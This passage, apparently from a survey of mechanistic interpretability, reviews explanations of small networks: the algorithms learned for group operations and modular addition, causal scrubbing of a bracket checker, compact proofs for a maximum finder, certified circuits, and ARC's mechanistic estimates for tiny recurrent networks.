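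Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the even-or-odd case. They argue instead that the logits follow the traces because the trace rises with the number of cosets that a candidate shares with the right answer. For the standard representation, the trace is the number of cards that both shuffles move to the same position, minus one. A network that counts matching cards would therefore produce the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices.

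### What each account missed

Wu and colleagues trained another 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. In all of them, each neuron used a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and was nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. Neither account fully explained how the neurons work together.

The matrix account left out what the ReLUs do. The coset account required a neuron's inputs to cancel when the positions match, but many choices of numbers satisfy that. Some of these also nearly cancel for most mismatches, which would make the neuron almost useless. The coset account also left the output weights largely unspecified and ignored the bias. It could not fully explain why each neuron uses only one representation, since functions that are constant on cosets usually mix several.

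Wu and colleagues combine the two. The standard representation acts on five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each card, and its matrices rearrange the vectors just as the shuffles rearrange the cards. The circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. A neuron for moving card 1 to position 5 does not fire when the combined shuffle makes that move. When it fires, it lowers the score of every candidate that makes the move and slightly raises the others. Firing neurons therefore lower the scores of wrong answers but never the score of the right one. The circuit still works by elimination, but the representation now determines the numbers. The representation also makes the idealised network's scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so if the network is right for one pair of shuffles, it is right for all 14,400.

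This account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The standard representation can work with a set of five vectors and so needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning explanations into programs that compute a network's guaranteed minimum accuracy faster than testing every input would.

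| Observation | Matrix account | Coset account | Combined account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron uses one representation | Fits | Explains only in part | Fits |
| Neurons are nearly constant on cosets | Not predicted | Fits | Fits |
| Absolute values lower the loss | Not predicted | Fits | Fits |
| The standard representation is especially common | Not explained | Not addressed | Explained |
| Guaranteed accuracy in 100 networks | No useful guarantee | 0% in all | At least 95% in 45 |

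The combined account gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks. Inspection showed that many of these networks didn't fit the account, for example because some of the 25 pairs were missing. Wu and colleagues therefore say they understand only about half of the networks. A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false, because it can also result from a partly correct explanation or a program that sets the guarantee too low.

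They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm as described, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results supported it only weakly. The ablations behind the matrix account are also weak evidence. They showed that the network needs the part of its activations that varies with the combined shuffle, but the combined account's elimination circuit also produces such a part. Both accounts fitted the weights and the ablation results, yet both misstated or left out essential steps of the algorithm. To choose between them, researchers had to ask how the ReLUs turn their inputs into the right scores.

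### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm, as are the solutions that simpler networks without attention learn. This algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number can be identified by its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a coset, and only one number is in both cosets.

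A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle for some frequency. In the example with *p* = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 to 1, 4 and 5, and frequency 3 to 1, 3 and 6. Only the right answer, 1, is in all three sets.

Their theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and counts from trained networks of all three kinds fit this prediction well. For a modulus of 113, their theorem implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Nanda and colleagues' five networks used three to five frequencies.

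The averaging argument for ReLU neurons also connects the clock and the pizza, because a small difference in how the neurons' phases are arranged can determine which pattern appears. The average is the clock's score if the phases for the two inputs vary independently from neuron to neuron, but it keeps the pizza's extra factor if each neuron uses the same phase for both inputs.

Whether this makes the clock and the pizza one algorithm depends on how much detail the description should include. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. The comparison is reasonable for someone who wants to know what networks have in common. But the shared description leaves out the pizza's difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which someone would need to know to predict where a particular network is most likely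 to fail. The theory also assumes that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues report that this holds across the architectures and moduli they tried, but they leave its extension to all groups as a conjecture to test.

Waves also appear in networks trained on more complicated tasks. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a network that learned a more complex form of arithmetic has a neuron whose inputs almost perfectly match a known construction for modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trains an image generator to draw the sum of two numbers shown as pictures and finds the products of sines and cosines that the trigonometric identities require.

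### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a generalised helix. A simple helix circles while moving steadily along its length, so it can record both a number's size and its place in a cycle. They propose that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm, turning the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b*. They used helices to model the outputs of important attention heads and MLP layers and the inputs to individual neurons, and tested the account with causal interventions.

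The claim that the model stores numbers on a helix is probably safer than the claim about how it adds them. The clock and pizza algorithms both start from circles, so finding a helix doesn't settle how the model combines numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) cites alongside Kantamneni and Tegmark, argues that language models use a "bag of heuristics" instead. A model could do both, using waves for part of a sum and narrower rules for the rest. Researchers have since traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds particular pairs of numbers.

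## Testing and proving explanations of a bracket checker and a maximum finder

The rival accounts of group operations were hard to compare partly because each left some steps vague. For two other small transformers, researchers wrote their whole explanation in a form a computer could check. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test for such explanations and applied it to a network that decides whether brackets are balanced. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used their explanation to prove that a network is accurate at finding the largest number in a list.

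### The bracket checker

A sequence of brackets is balanced if all its brackets can be paired up, with each opening bracket before its closing bracket. Redwood's network classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and it is right on 99.99% of random sequences. It has three layers with two attention heads each. The heads can attend in both directions, and the network gives its answer at a special start token before the first bracket.

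A person could check a sequence by reading it from right to left, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. The sequence is balanced if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. The researchers hypothesized that the network does something similar with proportions, computing for each position the share of opening brackets from there to the end. In a balanced sequence, the share for the whole sequence is exactly half (the equal count test), and no position has a share above half (the horizon test).

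The sequence "())(" passes the equal count test but fails the horizon test at position 4, because nothing closes the last bracket.

| Position | Brackets from here to the end | Share that are opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 |)( | 1/2 |
| 2 | ))( | 1/3 |
| 3 | )( | 1/2 |
| 4 | ( | 1 |

The researchers assigned each step to a part of the network. Head 0.0 computes the shares by attending about equally to all later brackets and writing in opposite directions for opening and closing ones. The first two MLP layers turn the shares into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the equal-count test to the start token, and head 2.1 does the same for the horizon test.

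### How causal scrubbing works

If head 2.0 only passes on the result of the equal count test, its output on one sequence that passes should be as good as its output on any other that passes. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps of this kind that a hypothesis allows and measures how well the network still performs:

1. The analyst writes the hypothesis as a small graph and matches each node to a part of the network.
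2. The analyst picks a test sequence, such as "())(".
3. For each head in the graph, the analyst draws a random sequence with the same result on that head's test and uses the head's output from that sequence. Here heads 1.0 and 2.0 each get a sequence that passes the equal count test, and head 2.1 gets one that fails the horizon test.
4. Everything else that feeds the answer gets its value from an unrelated random sequence.
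5. The analyst repeats this for many test sequences and averages the loss, using the right answers for the original sequences.

If the hypothesis also covers where a head gets its information, the analyst makes the same kinds of swap one stage earlier. The test of Redwood's most detailed hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 sequences in a single run.

The score is the percentage of the network's performance that remains. It is 100% when the loss equals the original network's, 0.0003, and 0% when the loss is 4.30, which is what the researchers got by shuffling the right answers among the sequences.

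Redwood Research prefers to replace a part's activation with one from another input rather than with a zero or an average. The part may never normally produce a zero or an average, and using one removes variation that later parts may rely on. An activation from a random input is always a value the part normally produces, but it is related to the current input only in the ways the hypothesis preserves.

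### The scores

| Hypothesis | Loss | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 run the equal count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% |
| The 93% version, plus what head 2.1 reads at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
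| The same, with a corrected formula for the shares | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these refinements together | 1.22 | 72% |

The researchers improved the first version of the hypothesis after noticing that heads 1.0 and 2.0 signalled "unbalanced" for any sequence that began with a closing bracket. They corrected the formula because head 0.0 also puts some attention on earlier brackets. Both changes made the hypothesis more accurate, but adding detail usually lowered the score, because a more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps and each swap can expose a mistake.

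The final 72% makes the explanation look better than it is. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a model that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, less than half the scrubbed network's 1.22. The researchers reasonably respond that the network is extremely confident, so each mistake the swaps introduce adds a lot to the loss. The scrubbed network was still right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but that is a modest gain for an explanation of a network that is almost never wrong.

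Redwood also tested the usual account of induction heads, which researchers had treated as well understood. The test used a two-layer language model and text where repeating an earlier sequence is often a good guess. The account recovered only 35% of the performance, so it left out much of what these heads do. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding more routes for information to the account, including one that let the head compare three tokens at a time.

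### False hypotheses that pass

A low causal scrubbing score is good evidence that a hypothesis is flawed, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is right. The first hypothesis about the bracket checker scored 88% even though it left out the check on the first bracket. Passing the equal count test and passing both checks usually go together, so a swap based only on the equal count test often preserves the result of both checks. If two properties always coincide in the data, causal scrubbing can't tell them apart.

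Errors can also cancel in the average. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) demonstrates this with small programs whose workings are known. One program should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1. To check the false claim that the program ignores this number, the test replaces it at random. In half of the cases the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter it changes from 1 to −1 and the error falls to 0, and in the other quarter it changes from −1 to 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false claim scores 100%.

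Looking at the error on each input would reveal this mistake. Cancellation is also more likely when a model performs badly, because the swaps then have more room to improve its answers. The bracket checker was nearly perfect on the test sequences, so cancellation probably had little effect on its scores.

In an example from an appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*, a false hypothesis provides a model with answers it never had. The model receives a number and has to guess one bit of a scrambled version of it, but it cannot compute that bit. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, which scores 0, so it averages 0.25 points over both.

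Suppose someone claims that the model gives the right answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing replaces each hard input with one that has the same output according to the claim. Half the time, this is an easy input on which the model happened to guess the bit that the hard round required. The scrubbed model therefore earns 10 points in half of the hard rounds, and its overall average rises to about 2.6. A score higher than the original model's would look suspicious by itself, but in a larger hypothesis the gain could hide a loss elsewhere.

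Similarly, the score for the bracket checker hypothesis rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers split head 2.1's input into several terms and sampled each from a different sequence, even though this made the hypothesis more specific. A single sequence sometimes carried a stray signal of imbalance, and mixing terms from several sequences diluted it. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

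Causal scrubbing also checks each node only by the result it computes. If a hypothesis has a single node for "sorts the list", any sorting method will pass. To test for a particular method, the analyst has to give each step its own node.

Redwood's proposed remedy is to let an adversary add details to the hypothesis or require that certain terms come from the same input. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would catch the examples above, but the researchers had no general way to combine two hypotheses that divide the network into different parts. They had hoped causal scrubbing could check explanations the way a proof checker checks mathematics, but they came to think that no efficient test would reject every false explanation.

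They also found the scores hard to interpret. In a comment on *Causal Scrubbing* a few months later, a member of the team admitted not knowing whether such scores meant an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in a later review that these results had led the team to abandon interpretability research. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models, and thinks researchers should judge their methods by whether they help with practical tasks.

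### The maximum finder

Gross and colleagues wanted a check that a false explanation couldn't pass. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer, and it gives its answer at the last position. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, wherever they are in the sequence, and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number 5 larger than another gets nearly 500 times as much. One of the hardest cases is a sequence such as 62, 63, 62, 62. The three 62s together get about 47% of the attention and the 63 gets 53%, so the network should still answer 63. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence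 in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove statements such as "this network is right on at least 95% of sequences". Each proof has two parts: a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates a network's accuracy, and the calculation itself, carried out on a particular network. The general argument is short, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

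The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. The researchers shortened it by using the network's structure to show that some sequences don't need checking.

Consider the sequence 20, 35, 50, 10, and ignore the small effect of position. The network makes a mistake if the score for any wrong answer exceeds the score for 50. Multiplying the difference between these two scores by the total of the attention weights before they are scaled to add up to 1 keeps its sign and turns it into a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. The sum for 20, 35, 50, 10 is the average of the sums for 20, 20, 50, 10 and 35, 35, 50, 10. If the network is right on both of those sequences, both sums favour 50, so their average does too, and the network is right on the original sequence.

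The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It accounts for position by assuming the least favourable order. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the reduction is much greater for longer lists.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For instance, attention depends very little on the last number and rises steadily with a number's size. A proof can therefore group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the network copies whichever would cause the most error. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, 100 of them combinations of such shortcuts, and ran them on all 151 networks.

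| Proof | Operations | Values left unexplained | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Cubic, checking three numbers at a time | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Below cubic, with grouping | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Shortcuts for both attention and the direct path | 2 million | 8,000 | 28.3% |

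The third column gives the number of values that a proof still needs from the network because the explanation doesn't determine them. Brute force needs a score for each of the 64 possible answers on every sequence. The direct path in the last row is the route by which the last number affects the answer without going through the attention head.

The researchers also applied the strategies to 604 more networks, including some that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For lists of 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

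### What the guarantee measures

A high guarantee is evidence of understanding only if it comes from a short proof that relies on the explanation, since brute force gives the highest guarantee without one. Unlike a causal scrubbing score, the guarantee can't be too high, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. If an analyst misunderstands the network, the proof is still valid but guarantees less.

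Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee also tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation better. The researchers measured fit by how closely a network's attention scores followed a single pattern based on size. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

However, as with group operations, a guarantee may be low only because the proof is weak. Suppose one part of a network contributes −10 when the largest number is odd and 10 when it is even, and another part does the reverse. Their total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst value of each separately has to allow for −20. A better proof calculates the second part's average contribution for each largest number and adds it to the first part before looking for the worst case. This change alone raised the average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

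The proof also establishes nothing about nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, because its bound is 95.3%. That bound is for accuracy when all sequences are equally likely, so it would be of little use to someone who mostly used the network on the difficult ones.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was structureless noise, Gross and colleagues' term for small leftovers in the weights that follow no pattern anyone can describe. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices together. Their product is very close to the simple pattern in which attention rises with size, and each matrix is also close to a simple pattern. Simplifying each matrix first and then bounding the combined error would take much less computation.

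This failed because the proof had to assume that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way. For example, if 100 independent errors are each 1 or −1, their total is usually between −20 and 20, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 100. In the trained networks, the worst-case limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. The researchers could have found the actual error by multiplying out the matrices, but they were trying to avoid that work.

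They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will probably be worse in deeper networks, where errors from one layer pass through the next. A proof could fail there even when the explanation covers everything a person would want to know. This is one reason later work estimates average performance instead of the worst case.

Gross and colleagues also never found a way to verify the copying step with little computation, which they attribute to not understanding how the weights implement it. They acknowledge that they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs, because the networks were simple enough to understand beforehand.

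### Adding an MLP layer

Most transformers also have MLP layers, whose ReLUs make this kind of argument harder. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip and colleagues studied the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The layer can be checked directly by running it on every pair of numbers, but they found a shortcut by interpreting its neurons as performing numerical integration. Trigonometry gives the exact value of the integral, so the proof only has to bound the error of the approximation. The computation this requires grows linearly with the number of parameters, and the bound is tight enough to be informative.

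This improves on treating the MLP as a black box, but it depends on the layer's neurons following regular waves, which is unusual. Wu and colleagues used the same general approach for their guarantees on group operations.

### Guarantees for circuits

Two projects provide guarantees for circuits that an automated search finds, without requiring anyone to explain the circuits. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses searches that return a different circuit when the examples change slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses whether a circuit gives the same output as the full model on untested inputs.

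| Work | What the guarantee covers | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | The network's accuracy is at least a stated figure | On average over all possible sequences |
| Anani and colleagues | A part stays in the circuit, or stays out of it | For every set of examples within a stated number of edits of the original |
| Hadad and colleagues | The circuit agrees with the model | For every input in a chosen continuous region |
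| Hadad and colleagues | The circuit stays aligned with the model when patched values change | For every value in a chosen continuous range |

Anani and colleagues delete examples at random, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A part is certified as in the circuit if the share of runs that include it is reliably above a threshold, and as out if the share that exclude it is. The method leaves undecided parts out of the circuit. With a threshold of *t* and a probability *d* of deleting each example, the certificate covers

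log(1.5 − *t*) / log *d*

edits, rounded down, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. For photographs, a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6 give a single edit. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, 0.9 and 0.95 give nine edits to a set of 100 prompts. The random sampling means that the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

As stated, the theorem guarantees that a certified decision won't change at all, but the proof covers only the majority vote. After nine edits, most runs would still include a certified edge, but the majority might fall below the threshold, and the method would then leave the edge undecided.

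A stable circuit may not be faithful to the full model. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 78% for the full model. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, they scored 94% and the full model only 7%, so the circuits don't reproduce the full model's mistakes. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own category, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would have scored 100%. The result for the indirect object task is easier to interpret. The certified circuit matched the full model's perfect accuracy with 13% of the edges, whereas the ordinary search needed 30%.

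The guarantees from Hadad and colleagues are closer to faithfulness in the sense of matching the full model. They rely on neural network verification, which proves statements about infinitely many inputs at once, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given one. The guarantee about patching addresses the problem that a circuit's score can depend on what replaces the other parts. For example, the circuit {*a*} in the max(*a*, *b*) network would not satisfy a guarantee that covered both 0 and 0.5 as replacements for *b*. Hadad and colleagues also certify that circuits are minimal, under several definitions of minimality.

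However, exact verification takes a lot of computation. According to Anani and colleagues, this limits the method to small models and simple image datasets, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

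## Second-largest-number networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Gross and colleagues' guarantees were often weak because a proof has to allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit AI safety organisation, instead uses an explanation to estimate, without proof, how often a network is right, and judges the explanation by how close the estimate comes.

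The test cases are the networks in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC released them during a dispute over how ambitious interpretability should be. It argues that anyone who hopes to understand large language models completely will probably first have to find it easy to understand networks with a few hundred parameters. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters but has failed to understand one with 432, despite a lot of effort. Olah's group had explained the main mechanism of a curve circuit with about 50,000 parameters, so ARC is applying a stricter standard.

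### Two neurons and two numbers

ARC has spent longest on recurrent networks that receive a list of numbers and have to give the position of the second-largest. For the list 4, 9, 7, the answer is the third position. A recurrent network reads the list one number at a time and updates the same neurons at each step. The neurons' activations make up the hidden state *h*, which starts at zero. Each number *x* changes it to

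ReLU(*Bh* + *Ax*).

After reading the last number, the network computes the logits *Ch*, one for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest logit. A network with *d* neurons that reads *n* numbers has three weight matrices. The last column of the table gives the values ARC wrote by hand for a ten-parameter network with two neurons that reads two numbers.

| Weights | What they connect | Size | Hand-built values |
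|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | The new number to the neurons | *d* × 1 | 1 and −1 |
| *B* | The neurons to the same neurons one step later | *d* × *d* | Rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| *C* | The neurons to the logits | *n* × *d* | Rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |

Suppose the list is 3, 5. The 3 gives the neurons totals of 3 and −3, which the ReLU turns into (3, 0). At the next step, multiplying (3, 0) by *B* gives (−3, 3). The 5 is added to the first total and subtracted from the second, giving (2, −2), which the ReLU turns into (2, 0). The logits are (2, −2), so the network picks the first position. This is correct because the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one.

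The hand-built network is right for every pair of different numbers. After the first step, the first neuron's value minus the second's equals the first number, even if that number is negative. The totals at the second step are therefore the second number minus the first, and the first number minus the second. Only one of these can be positive, and it determines the answer.

### Where the trained network goes wrong

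ARC also trained a network of this size, which gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong. To compare it with the hand-built version, ARC rescaled the trained network's neurons so that *A* contained 1 and −1, which doesn't change the network's answers. The two diagonal entries of *B* were then between −1 and 0, and the other two were at least 1. The signs in *C* matched the hand-built ones. The trained network is therefore an inexact version of the same design.

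Its behaviour depends on which neurons are active at the end.

| Second number | Active neurons | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the first | First only | Always right |
| Fairly close to the first | Both | Wrong only if the numbers are almost equal |
| Well below the first | Second only | Always right |

The boundaries between these cases are different for positive and negative first numbers, so there are six regions. Within each region, the difference between the logits is a fixed multiple of the first number minus a fixed multiple of the second. When only one neuron is active, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. When both are active, the answer is always right only if the two multiples are equal. In the trained network they agree to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network might get the order of 2 and 2.0005 wrong, but not the order of 2 and 2.01.

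This is enough to calculate the error rate. ARC draws the numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so if each pair is a point on a plane, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The pairs the network gets wrong fill two thin wedges whose angles add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full turn is 2π radians, so the network should be wrong on about one pair in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this.

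### Grading an explanation

ARC counts this as an explanation because it produces a mechanistic estimate, which is deduced from the network's weights and not from sampled runs, of the network's performance. Such estimates can be very crude. For example, someone who knew only that a network chooses among ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore uses two measures of an estimate's quality.

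The simpler measure compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling at equal compute. Sampling runs the network on random inputs and counts how often it is right. Measuring accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000 this way would take tens of thousands of runs, whereas the calculation above takes a handful of operations. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC prefers to average over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or by retraining from different random seeds.

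The other measure, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves or relies on. ARC counts this in bits, where ten bits are as surprising as a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row. Some bits come from accuracy that is still surprising after the explanation, and others come from checks within the explanation that could easily have come out differently. For the 10-parameter network, the estimate is almost exact, so nearly all the bits come from the checks.

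| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each entry of *B* is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of the two multiples is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| That the multiples agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two regions with both neurons active | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Steps that work for any weights, such as rescaling the neurons, don't count toward the total. The four comparisons in the second row follow from the checks in the first, so the total could arguably be 36.

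ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization used to select the weights. Random weights rarely do the task, so training had to find unusual ones, and the explanation should not involve more coincidence than training introduced. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the two multiples nearly equal in both regions, but it did not calculate how many bits training used.

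### Three numbers, then ten

Checking regions one at a time works only for very small networks. With two neurons and two steps, there are 16 conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons, and only six occur. With 16 neurons and ten steps, there are 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. Most of these probably never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Checking them all would take more computation than sampling does. It would also take more bits than writing down the weights, and training can't have used more bits than that.

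The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC found approximate symmetries in it, which reduced the number of separate checks. The researchers made two mechanistic estimates of its accuracy, using different amounts of compute, and both were roughly as efficient as sampling. They are less certain that the explanation passes surprise accounting, so they say only that they "more-or-less" understand this network. They also used the analysis to write an improved version by hand, which is 99.99% accurate.

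The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons, and together they track the largest number so far. With small weights ignored and the rest rounded, their updates are:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

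new neuron 4 = ReLU(*x* − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value.

Three more neurons build on this pair. Each holds a maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. For the list 2, 5, 3, 4, the idealised values are:

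| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the end, neuron 7 is 1 because the largest number, 5, is 1 more than the latest number, 4. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5, and it is 0 because the largest remaining number is the latest. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC extended this idea to write a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate.

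ARC explained only these five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, so ARC could not isolate them in the same way. It also could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-written network. Even the decoded neurons follow their formulas only approximately, and the error matters more for the more complex ones, which build on the others. ARC has not worked out how much this error affects the network's answers. The explanation of the five neurons doesn't show why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 80%, though it might count as a success by the looser standards of many circuit studies.

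### Readers' attempts

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, as efficiently as sampling does. It said that doing so for this network, or for most of the larger ones in the collection, would be a major research breakthrough.

Several readers made partial progress. One found a formula that explains 99.2% of the variance in what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden state. It uses the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. But that reader had not examined ten of the other neurons and had only partly worked out how the weights produce the pattern.

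Another reader, Martin Keane, provisionally sorted the neurons into comparators, wave neurons, bridge neurons and a few special cases. Keane also found that the network was 100% accurate when every number except the two largest was zero. Setting the smaller numbers to zero makes it easier to see how the network finds the answer, because an analyst can work out which neurons are active and treat each step as linear. But the result also suggests that the network's mistakes come from the smaller numbers, so an estimate of its accuracy has to include them.

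A reply to one of these attempts pointed out that a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce correlations from the weights rather than just observe them. No one seems to have met the challenge since.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC considers its analysis of these networks fairly traditional interpretability and mainly a warm-up. It wants an algorithm that can produce mechanistic estimates for much larger networks, and has focused on matching sampling, which it expects to be easier than full understanding. *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this aim as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle.

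The principle is roughly that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator whose squared error is no larger than random sampling's at equal compute, provided the estimator receives a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of weights. Because it could simply contain the network's accuracy, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version of the principle requires a way to build the explanation during training, in at most a fixed multiple of the training time.

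Knowing a network's structure could make it easier to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a system does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

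ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's perspective, offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs and the available explanation suggests that its average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by about a million possible inputs, or 0.0001, because the explanation gives no reason to think that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones.

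That estimate would be very wrong if the network always output 1, but ARC believes that such a network would have a structural reason for its behaviour, which a better explanation would include. The principle therefore depends on the belief that any pattern too strong to be chance has a reason short enough to write down. Gross and colleagues had doubted this for the small errors in their proofs, but an estimator, unlike a proof, can treat such errors as unrelated until there is reason to believe otherwise.

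### Estimates for wide random networks

The best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) considered MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They used the weights of a particular network to estimate each output's average over all inputs, without running any inputs through the network.

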